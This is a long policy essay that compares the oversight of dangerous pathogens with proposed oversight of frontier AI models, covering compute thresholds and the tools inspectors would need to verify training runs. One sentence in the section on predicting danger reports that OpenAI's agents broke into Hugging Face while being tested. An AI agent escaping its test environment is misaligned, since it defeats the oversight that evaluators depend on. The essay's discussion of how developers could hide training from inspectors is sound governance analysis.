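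In 2001, letters containing anthrax made 22 people ill, and five of them died. Two laws passed the next year expanded the programme. Laboratories now had to register to possess or use a listed agent, not just to transfer one, and the Department of Agriculture had to list agents that threaten animals and plants. The government gained much more power over each listed agent, but the programme still did not cover unlisted ones.

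The Federal Select Agent Program's report for 2024 describes how a laboratory registers:

1. The laboratory submits a form naming the agents it wants to hold, the people who will have access, the rooms they will use and the work they will do.
2. The FBI checks each person's records, and repeats the check every three years.
3. Inspectors visit to confirm that the form is accurate and the laboratory follows the rules.
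4. The programme issues a certificate for the work described. The laboratory must ask before transferring an agent, and must report any theft, loss or release.

At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had access. The FBI check rarely excludes anyone. In 2024 it identified 18 people whom the law bars from access, most commonly because they were in the country illegally, while the programme granted 4,210 approvals. A records check also cannot reveal what a trusted scientist will do later. The FBI concluded that a researcher at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. A custodian that gathered dangerous models in one place would face the same kind of insider risk.

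### How the list shrank

Under the 2002 law, health officials must consider how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads and whether vaccines or treatments exist, and must review the list at least every two years. In 2011, an expert panel scored all 82 listed agents against 20 criteria to decide which needed stricter security (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011). Those chosen are now called Tier 1 agents, and about half of the registered organisations hold at least one.

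The programme counted 67 agents in 2020. The list had 68 entries at the end of 2024, and officials removed five in January 2025, leaving 63. Part of the fall from 82 may reflect how officials count related viruses, but the number of registered organisations has also generally declined since 2015.

Agents come off the select-agent list slowly. *USDA proposes updates to registration list and regulations for "select-agent" pathogens*, in Bovine Veterinarian, reported that the fourth biennial review had proposed removing two species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. They stayed on the list for years, until January 2025. The same review proposed removing a weakened strain of anthrax, but that strain was still listed at the end of 2024 and was not among the five agents that officials removed in January 2025.

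The delay mattered because laboratories overseen by the health department registered *Brucella* species more often than any other agents. The Department of Agriculture's inspection service, APHIS, said that removing these regulatory barriers would "greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics". In effect, it admitted that listing had held back useful work.

Other evidence of the burden is harder to interpret. One of the seven organisations that won approval in 2024 had applied in 2019, though applicants may cause some of the delay. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University estimated that research on anthrax and Ebola cost roughly two to five times as much per published paper after the new laws as before. But government funding for this research rose quickly in the same years, which could also have reduced the number of papers per dollar.

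These burdens fall on a small part of biology. A scientist who works on an unlisted organism can ignore the programme, so the list has kept the mandate narrow for three decades.

### From fifteen agents to any biological agent

Controlling who holds a pathogen does not determine which experiments they may do with it. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes how scientists announced in 2011 that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work while governments considered how to respond.

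The 2012 American policy on dual-use research applied to federally funded work that involved both one of 15 named agents and one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Making plague bacteria resistant to an antibiotic therefore qualified for review, but the same experiment on an unlisted bacterium did not.

Coronaviruses were not among the 15 agents. In 2017 the government added a separate review for enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic, whether or not they were on the list. The review relied on officials to recognise such work and refer it, which they rarely did. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that the review panel considered only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The panel never vetted American-funded work on coronaviruses in Wuhan that, in the magazine's view, it should have reviewed.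 A broad definition can therefore have little effect if the people who apply it have reasons to decide that nothing qualifies.

The Biden administration tried to combine the two approaches. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), in Science, reported that the administration's new policy would send more studies for special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal that many scientists had opposed. In May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier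 policies had not covered.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026. It explicitly abandons the list of agents in favour of what it calls a risk-based approach:

| Policy | Organisms and toxins | Experiments | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 named agents | Seven kinds | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
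| 2024 | All select agents, other high-risk pathogens and possible pandemic pathogens | Similar kinds | Review before funding |
| 2026 | Any biological agent | Seven outcomes, almost the same as in 2012 | No federal funding; independent review of borderline cases |

The definition of dangerous experiments hardly changed between 2012 and 2026. The policy became broader mainly because the government stopped limiting it to a list of agents.

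### How a definition by function reaches ordinary work

The 2026 policy defines a biological agent as any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, or cause food, water or equipment to deteriorate, which includes mould that spoils bread. One of the seven outcomes is resistance to a useful treatment. Researchers testing a new antibiotic often produce this outcome by growing bacteria until some become resistant, to learn how the drug might fail.

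Such work counts as dangerous gain-of-function research only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an overwhelmed health system or a loss of agricultural trade. How narrow the ban is therefore depends almost entirely on how officials interpret that phrase. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from ["too permissive to too restrictive"](S17).

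The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Gigi Gronvall, who thinks the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research of all kinds.

The government disagrees. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, says the policy replaces several complex and subjective standards with one clear one and is not intended to impede basic research. The projects suspended since 2025 give the critics some support. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, 40 projects remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

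Every institution that receives federal money for life sciences must evaluate all its research in the field, including work funded by others, to find the few prohibited experiments. Lead scientists must state in writing whether each proposal meets the definition. A single independent body reviews the borderline proposals and may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is harmless. An institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years over a false statement.

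Premise 4 of the collapse argument holds in biology, since nobody can tell which work is dangerous without examining all of it. But the policy requires approval only for the borderline cases, and scientists do most of the examining themselves. A custodian of AI could copy this design but audit all of the developers' statements instead of a quarter, because there are far fewer frontier training runs than biology projects.

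The policy exempts purely computational research, except where it involves countries or organisations of concern. A scientist may use AI to design a new virus, but the policy applies once the scientist makes it. For biological design, the government has so far chosen to control the physical work.

The system was still incomplete in late 2026. Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, and institutions had until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The suspension of funding was to last until the new system was in place. Officials were also considering how to extend the rules to privately funded research. Separately, the National Institutes of Health's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to widen the agency's biosafety rules from research with engineered genetic material to all biohazards, while easing the requirements for low-risk work.

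### Predicting danger from genes

A rule based on function would be easier to apply if a laboratory could predict an organism's danger from its genes. NIH asked the National Research Council what scientific advances this would require. The resulting report, *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), concluded that an accurate oversight system based on prediction was not feasible. A microbe's ability to cause disease depends on how its genes work together and on the host it infects, so it cannot be predicted accurately from the microbe's sequence alone.

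The council suggested using sequences to clarify the existing list. Natural variation and genetic engineering make it unclear where a named species ends, so a laboratory may not know whether a modified virus still counts as a listed one. Software could settle this by comparing the virus's genome with those of listed agents. The council also proposed a "yellow flag" system to draw attention to other sequences of concern. Prediction has improved since 2010, but the 2026 policy still relies on expert judgement.

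AI developers have a similar problem, because nobody can read a model's dangerous abilities from its weights. But they can test a finished model, whereas testing whether an altered virus spreads more easily may require making the dangerous virus. A functional definition is therefore more practical for AI than for biology, provided that the tests are good and the model cannot escape from them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during such a test.

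### What an AI list would name

Select agents are physical things with fairly stable identities. An inspector can check a laboratory's freezer against its inventory, and a laboratory that leaves the programme must document that it has destroyed or transferred all its agents. These checks are imperfect because someone can grow more bacteria from a single vial, and model weights are even easier to copy.

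A capability is less stable than a pathogen because it depends on how people use the model. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model more persuasive by adding a system to choose its replies. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so a law that listed model weights would treat them alike. If the law listed products instead, it would not account for what a thief could do with Fable 5's weights.

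Listing weights would give a custodian definite items to count. It could identify each file by a digital fingerprint, but a single step of fine-tuning can change the fingerprint. The law would therefore have to cover every model derived from a listed one, much as the council proposed drawing a boundary around each listed pathogen. The select agent list already has such an entry, which covers viruses made by adding the virulence factors of the original SARS virus to the virus that causes COVID-19. A rule about derived models would still not cover a model trained from scratch, or one trained on a listed model's answers.

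A list of models would also go out of date much faster than a list of pathogens. Officials review the select agent list every two years, while Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. To keep even a short list current, a custodian would have to test every new frontier model before release.

The 2012 policy suggests a compromise that limits what is examined and defines what makes it dangerous. Forethought's proposal has the same structure, since it restricts only training runs that exceed a computing threshold and aim at a prohibited capability. Such a mandate could widen without any change to the prohibited capabilities. After a serious incident involving a small model, legislators might remove the computing threshold, just as the government removed the list of 15 agents from the biology rules.

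### Sorting models into hazard levels

Biologists also sort laboratories into four biosafety levels, from simple precautions at level 1 to sealed rooms and protective suits at level 4. In 2024, 77% of the organisations registered for select agents had approval to work at level 3 and 3% at level 4. In 2023 Anthropic adopted AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on this system, which require stricter security and safeguards for more dangerous models.

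Other companies now use related schemes. METR identified common elements in twelve developers' policies, including capability thresholds at which an ability would pose severe risk and require new precautions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control.

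METR (2025) also published an example framework with risk tiers, which draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR presents it as an aid to compliance and does not claim it reduces risks to acceptable levels. In all these schemes, companies write the tiers and place their own models in them. A custodian would need the authority to set the tiers and repeat the tests.

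Companies have tried to account for changes in a model's capabilities. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities, or if connecting the model to new systems increases the risk. A pathogen stored in a freezer does not need this kind of reassessment. Under such rules, a model's classification could expire while the model was in use, so a custodian would have to keep inspecting it after release.

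Separate tiers for each capability suit a narrow mandate better than one hazard level for the whole model. Suppose a model's hacking capability is highly dangerous but its biological design capability is not. With separate tiers, the custodian could restrict access to the hacking capability and leave biology requests alone. A single level set by the model's most dangerous capability would apply the strictest rules to everything the model does.

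But some precautions cannot apply to one capability alone. A classifier can block only hacking requests, but a company cannot secure only the part of an ordinary model's weights that makes it good at hacking. Once a model reaches the top tier for any of the four capabilities, the custodian has to secure all of its weights. If every frontier model reaches that tier in hacking, a mandate over hacking alone would set the security rules for all of them, though companies could still decide what to train and sell access to most of what their models can do.

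## Compute thresholds and the models they come to cover

A custodian can place a model in a risk tier only after the developer has trained it and the custodian has tested it. Lawmakers who want a criterion they can apply earlier have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer knows this number roughly in advance because it has to reserve the chips.

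In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) advised California on how to define the models its laws cover. They argue that training compute correlates strongly with advanced capabilities, is difficult to disguise and lets most companies tell whether a rule applies to them. But they recommend compute only as a first filter, because tests of capability track risk more closely. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) criticises the best-known American threshold as arbitrary. Weil and colleagues reply that governments use speed limits even though choosing 65 miles per hour instead of 66 is also arbitrary.

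### Estimating training compute

For a language model, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens of training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

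6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but less than half of the American figure of 10^26.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so N includes only those. A model with trillions of parameters can therefore take less compute to train than its size suggests. The formula covers only pretraining, so a developer has to add the compute for reinforcement learning and other later stages. Most companies do not publish the figures for their commercial models, so outsiders often cannot calculate the total. A custodian would have to ask the company or monitor its data centres.

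### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California | 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 |
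| New York | 10^26 FLOP | Same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 10^26 FLOP | Same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

The 2023 order required developers to tell the government about training runs above the threshold and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, but the states kept its figure of 10^26.

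The EU rule depends most heavily on training compute. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". *Training Compute Thresholds* explains that the provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it from theft. The provider can try to show that its model does not pose this risk, but until it succeeds, the duties apply whatever the model can do.

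The state laws name particular dangers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that all three states define catastrophic risk almost identically. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the term means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. This list covers biological design and offensive cyber but omits persuasion and automated AI research.

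However, a company must assess a model for these dangers only if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A model above that threshold counts as a frontier model even if it is useless for hacking and biology, and a dangerous model below it does not count.

The revenue test selects companies. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and $100 million on compute in total, until an amendment substituted the revenue test. The original law also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's answers, if their compute cost more than $5 million, as the legal publisher JD Supra reported. The amended law uses the same compute threshold as California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and California's law does not mention distillation.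 Distilled models usually take far less compute than the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so most would no longer be covered.

In Illinois, a size threshold also determines which developers must register to do business. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. Registration is weaker than licensing, but the requirement applies to every frontier model from a large company, including those that pose none of the named dangers.

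### A fixed threshold covers more models each year

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that companies would use 40% of it to train models for release, falling to 30% from 2027. They divided training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

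These are their median forecasts of the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals:

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecasts were close at first. The method estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had counted 24. By mid-April 2025 the count was about 30, with two models above 10^26. At that pace, the total would have reached about 45 by the end of the year, matching the median forecast. This is a weak test, because Kumar and Manning used real data to set the size of the largest 2024 model, and a few months of data are weak evidence about 2028.

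The figures for 2026 are harder to check because companies disclose so little. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on an online forum, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. If other companies had the same trouble, there may be fewer models above 10^26 than forecast. But the state laws also count compute used for reinforcement learning, which would push some models over the threshold. Some models in the forecast are available only in China, so they don't fall under every law.

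If the forecasts are roughly right, a custodian's mandate with a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover about seven models in 2025 and 81 in 2028. Kumar and Manning expect only 27 models to exceed 10^27 FLOP by then, so about two-thirds of the 81 would be between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, well below the largest training runs. The mandate would therefore expand to many models no longer at the frontier without a legislative vote to widen it.

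### Better methods lower the compute a capability needs

A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a threshold that is meant to mark a certain capability has to fall. If the compute needed shrinks by a factor of g each year, then after t years

new threshold = old threshold ÷ g^t

If g = 3, a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP falls to 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, after three years. By October 2026, three years after the 2023 executive order, a regulator would therefore have needed a threshold lower than the EU's to cover every model as capable as a 2023 model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

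Most published estimates of g are close to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of them. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4. Over three years, these rates would lower a threshold of 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^24, 3.7 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^24 respectively.

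Small experiments give a lower figure. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, which is slightly less than doubling every year. But the largest of these runs used only 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American threshold. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. A threshold near the frontier may therefore have to fall faster than a low one.

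Some developers are well ahead of the average in compute efficiency. Magic, a small AI developer, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting unseen text with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic used around half the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3, or roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies about 8 × 10^24 for DeepSeek's model. Both figures are below the EU threshold. Magic then scaled up its run tenfold and beat every open base model it tested, still with less than a fiftieth of 10^26 FLOP. The company's stated goal is to automate AI research.

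Magic's result shows that a capable model can be trained with far less compute than a statutory threshold, although predicting text is not the same as doing research, and a pretrained model needs further training before it is useful.

### What the pretraining loss data add

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, predict code from its own software that they had not seen in training. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis by the evaluator METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI's models improve as much on this measure in six months as they did in the previous three and a half years.

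Log-perplexity also falls when a company trains a bigger model, so its faster fall does not mean that the compute needed for a given capability is now falling seven times as fast. In gw's view, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI solved its scaling problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used a backlog of computing power, all at about the same time. If so, the pace should slow once the backlog is gone. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test used little data.

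The analysis therefore doesn't supply a better value of g, but it does show the danger of writing a rate of decline into law. A 2025 statute that lowered the threshold on a fixed schedule would have assumed steady progress, and within a year OpenAI's progress was very uneven.

Better training methods make it hard to keep a mandate narrow without missing dangerous models. If the custodian lowers its threshold from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to account for these methods, it would cover more than 77 models instead of 24 at the end of 2026, on Kumar and Manning's median forecast. If it leaves the threshold where it is, it covers fewer models but misses small ones with the same abilities as those it was set up to guard.

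The custodian could raise the threshold if the capability it marks stopped adding much danger, for instance once maintainers had fixed the software flaws that a 2023 model could find. This works better for hacking than for biological design, because a virus that was dangerous in 2023 is still dangerous.

### Compute spent after pretraining

Two models with similar pretraining can differ greatly in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later model that reasons at length before answering. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase finds that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from later stages.

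The American state laws allow for this by adding the compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification to that of the original training run. This makes the threshold harder to avoid but could also broaden what it covers. Read literally, the Illinois definition might cover a university that briefly fine-tunes an open-weight model already above 10^26 FLOP. If the university's total revenue exceeded $500 million a year, it might also face the heavier duties, which the legislature probably did not intend. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 avoid most such cases by making a company that modifies a model responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute.

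None of these laws counts the compute used to run a finished model. Goemans and colleagues describe how much this compute can improve performance. With a technique that generates many answers and combines them, a Qwen model with four billion parameters performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using between 1.5 and 2.5 times as many tokens. A regulator could not simply add this compute to the total, because it has no upper limit and depends on each user, so the developer of a model just below the threshold cannot know the amount in advance.

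### Ways to keep a threshold up to date

A regulator can tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator identifies the largest existing model and, for the next three months, covers any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35. A cutoff of about a third would cover six to eight.

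Those numbers suit an inspectorate with a fixed budget. But the rule stops covering models when they fall behind, even if they are as dangerous as before. If one company trained a model at 10^28 FLOP, every new model below 10^27 would fall outside the rule, including some that the custodian had considered too dangerous to leave alone a month earlier. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which a company may keep secret. A relative threshold covers the frontier by definition, so it cannot make the mandate narrower than the frontier.

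*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes that safety standards use pretraining loss as a shared measure instead of training compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his plan as one in which companies would adopt common loss limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. These limits would not need lowering as methods improved, because a run that reached the same loss with less compute would still reach the same limit.

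Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but warns that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. Lorica summarises two further worries from Anthropic, that companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Losses are also hard to compare between companies that divide text into tokens differently. Magic measures loss per byte to remove that difference, but companies would still have to agree on a common test text and keep it out of their training data.

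Weil and colleagues favour using compute to decide which models undergo capability tests, and the results to decide which ones face the full set of duties. This is the most promising remedy for a narrow mandate because the tests can target a specific danger. The custodian would still have to test every model above the threshold, and small models below it would go untested.

Exemptions can remove some models that a threshold covers unnecessarily. Weil and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider exempting small businesses, some start-ups and open-source developers, giving others lighter duties, and creating a way to exempt a model that has not contributed to the relevant danger after months of use. They would allow restrictions on open-source models if evidence showed a serious added risk. For a custodian, exemptions based on the type of company are risky, since a small company's model may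 be as dangerous as a large one's. Exempting a model based on its record is safer, but new tools can later give that model new abilities.

Finally, a legislature can let an agency revise the threshold. The EU has done this, and Kumar and Manning note that its AI Office can raise or lower the threshold. In Illinois, by contrast, only the legislature can change it, though the state's emergency management agency must report every year from January 2029 and may recommend changes. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in January 2029 will match a 10^26 run from January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make as it implements its own law.

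Legislators have reason to hesitate before letting an agency change its own scope, because the agency may extend it far beyond the original purpose. Weil and colleagues would limit this with a purpose clause. Their example allows updates to cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain, or that "materially and substantially increase the risk of harm X". Either condition is enough, so the first alone would let an agency cover every frontier model, since each is likely to lead in some domain. A legislature that wanted a narrow mandate would have to enact only the second condition, and the agency would then need evidence about a specific harm before it could add a model.

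### Whether a threshold can select one capability

The biological threshold in the 2023 executive order came closest to covering only models with a dangerous capability. It was set at 10^23 FLOP, below the order's general threshold, and applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences. It would have covered specialised design models but not a chatbot or coding assistant trained with the same compute.

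But the biological threshold covered a whole field of science, and most work in that field is harmless. The largest version of Evo 2, the open genome model, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the standard formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, some 22 times the threshold. The threshold would have treated it the same as a model trained on the viruses that its developers left out. It would also have missed general models that give advice on virology, because they learn mostly from ordinary text. And it would have missed software like the drug-design program that proposed nerve agents, which used very little compute.

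No compute threshold would work well for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as persuasive as GPT-4o. It has eight billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That training took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the 3.8 × 10^25 that Kumar and Manning use for GPT-4o. A threshold low enough to include Llama 3.1 8B would also cover a vast number of other models.

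A custodian of hacking could try to count only the compute that a developer spends on hacking exercises. This would make sense if Millidge is right that such exercises gave Claude Mythos Preview its skill. But the custodian would have to inspect the training tasks and decide which ones counted. The measure would also have missed Moonshot's model, which became very good at exploits without hacking exercises. The current American review avoids these problems by using a cyber benchmark instead of compute.

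Specialised data make a compute threshold for any single capability less reliable. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. Magic's efficiency gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 120-fold on computer science papers but only 21-fold on mathematics papers. A developer who concentrates on one dangerous subject can reach a given level of capability in it with much less compute than a general developer, so the threshold for that subject would have to fall faster than the average estimates suggest.

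Of the dangerous capabilities, automated AI research fits a compute threshold best, because it depends on the general abilities that large training runs improve. For the same reason, a custodian responsible for automated AI research can't use the threshold to exclude most frontier models.

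## What verifying a narrow ban requires an inspector to see

A compute threshold tells a custodian which training runs to examine, but not what to look for in them. Suppose developers may train any model they like, except that only the custodian may build one that can break into computer systems. Premise 4 of the collapse argument holds that nobody can tell which runs will produce such a model without examining them all. To enforce the ban, an inspector would have to establish five things:

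1. that a training run exists;
2. how much computation it uses;
3. what data and tasks the developer trains the model on;
4. what the finished model can do;
5. what anyone does to the model afterwards.

Researchers have proposed several tools for this work:

| Tool | What it reveals | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns the chips and where they are | Outsiders can trace most chips to an owner, but few to a building |
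| Data-centre reports, satellites and power meters | Large sites, and the most computation they could do | Usable now for large sites |
| Training records that inspectors can re-run | The data and tasks behind a model | Tested on small models |
| On-chip mechanisms and network monitors | Whether the chips did the work the developer declared | Some security features exist, but no complete system |
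| Capability tests | Some of what a model can do | In use, but cannot show that an ability is absent |
| On-site staff, interviews and whistleblowers | The purpose of the work, and secret projects | Ready to use |

The technical tools for verification are the least ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogued 28 mechanisms and found that governments could easily set up whistleblower programmes and interviews, but that monitoring how chips are used still needs much more research. Martin and Kelly are more confident in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders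 can verify and audit.

Much of this research assumes that the inspector and the developer belong to rival countries. A national custodian has an easier job, because it can search offices and prosecute people who lie. Scher and Thiergart (2024) add in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

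### Finding a run and measuring its size

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the buildings for only 15% of the chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government should be able to find more.

Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its top speed, a site with 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. To finish sooner, a developer needs a larger site, which is easier to see, or several smaller ones working together.

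New chips are easier to track than those already sold. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, so a registry could track each new chip from the factory to the data centre. For chips already sold, the registry would have to rely on owners' declarations and a search for undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail before any other part of an enforcement system as dangerous training takes less computation.

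### Reconstructing what a model learned

Since the chips do not reveal the purpose of a run, inspectors need to see its code and data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for checking both:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints.
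3. Inspectors choose a random sample of chips, and the developer produces the record that accounts for each saved copy.
4. Inspectors and the developer re-run parts of the training to confirm that the record would produce those copies.
5. Governments track chips from the factory, so that a developer cannot hide some of them.

The system Shavit describes would show inspectors how much computation a training run used, what data went into it, and how much of it was reinforcement learning. Inspectors could also test the resulting model. Shavit presents the system as a design with several unsolved problems, including the many chips already in use that lack the necessary security features.

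Inspectors cannot afford to repeat every training run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that a government that tried would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The paper proposes a check that needs less computing and relies on a model being unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. Inspectors can test each checkpoint on 1% of the text that the developer claims to have used just before it. These tests took about 1.3% as much computing as the original training and caught several kinds of false training record, mainly in experiments on a small model from the GPT-2 family.

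These tests cannot find material that a developer left out of the record, because inspectors don't know what text to try. Re-running a stretch of training did reveal that 5% of its data was undeclared computer code, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could still hide a modest amount of data in a few stretches. Their method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the data in advance. This gap is serious for a custodian of hacking, because developers would probably use hacking exercises at that stage.

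Monitoring devices could cover more of the work. Harack and colleagues expect new on-chip mechanisms to take years to reach enough data centres, while devices attached to the network might take only months to build and install. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes recording a digital fingerprint of all the traffic in and out of a data centre. The developer could later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic, but somebody would still have to decide whether the work was legal.

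Employees often know a project's purpose without any of this equipment. The whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which Scher suggests as a model, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. But a few loyal employees might be able to run hacking exercises without telling anyone else.

### Why a size limit is easier to check than a ban on one skill

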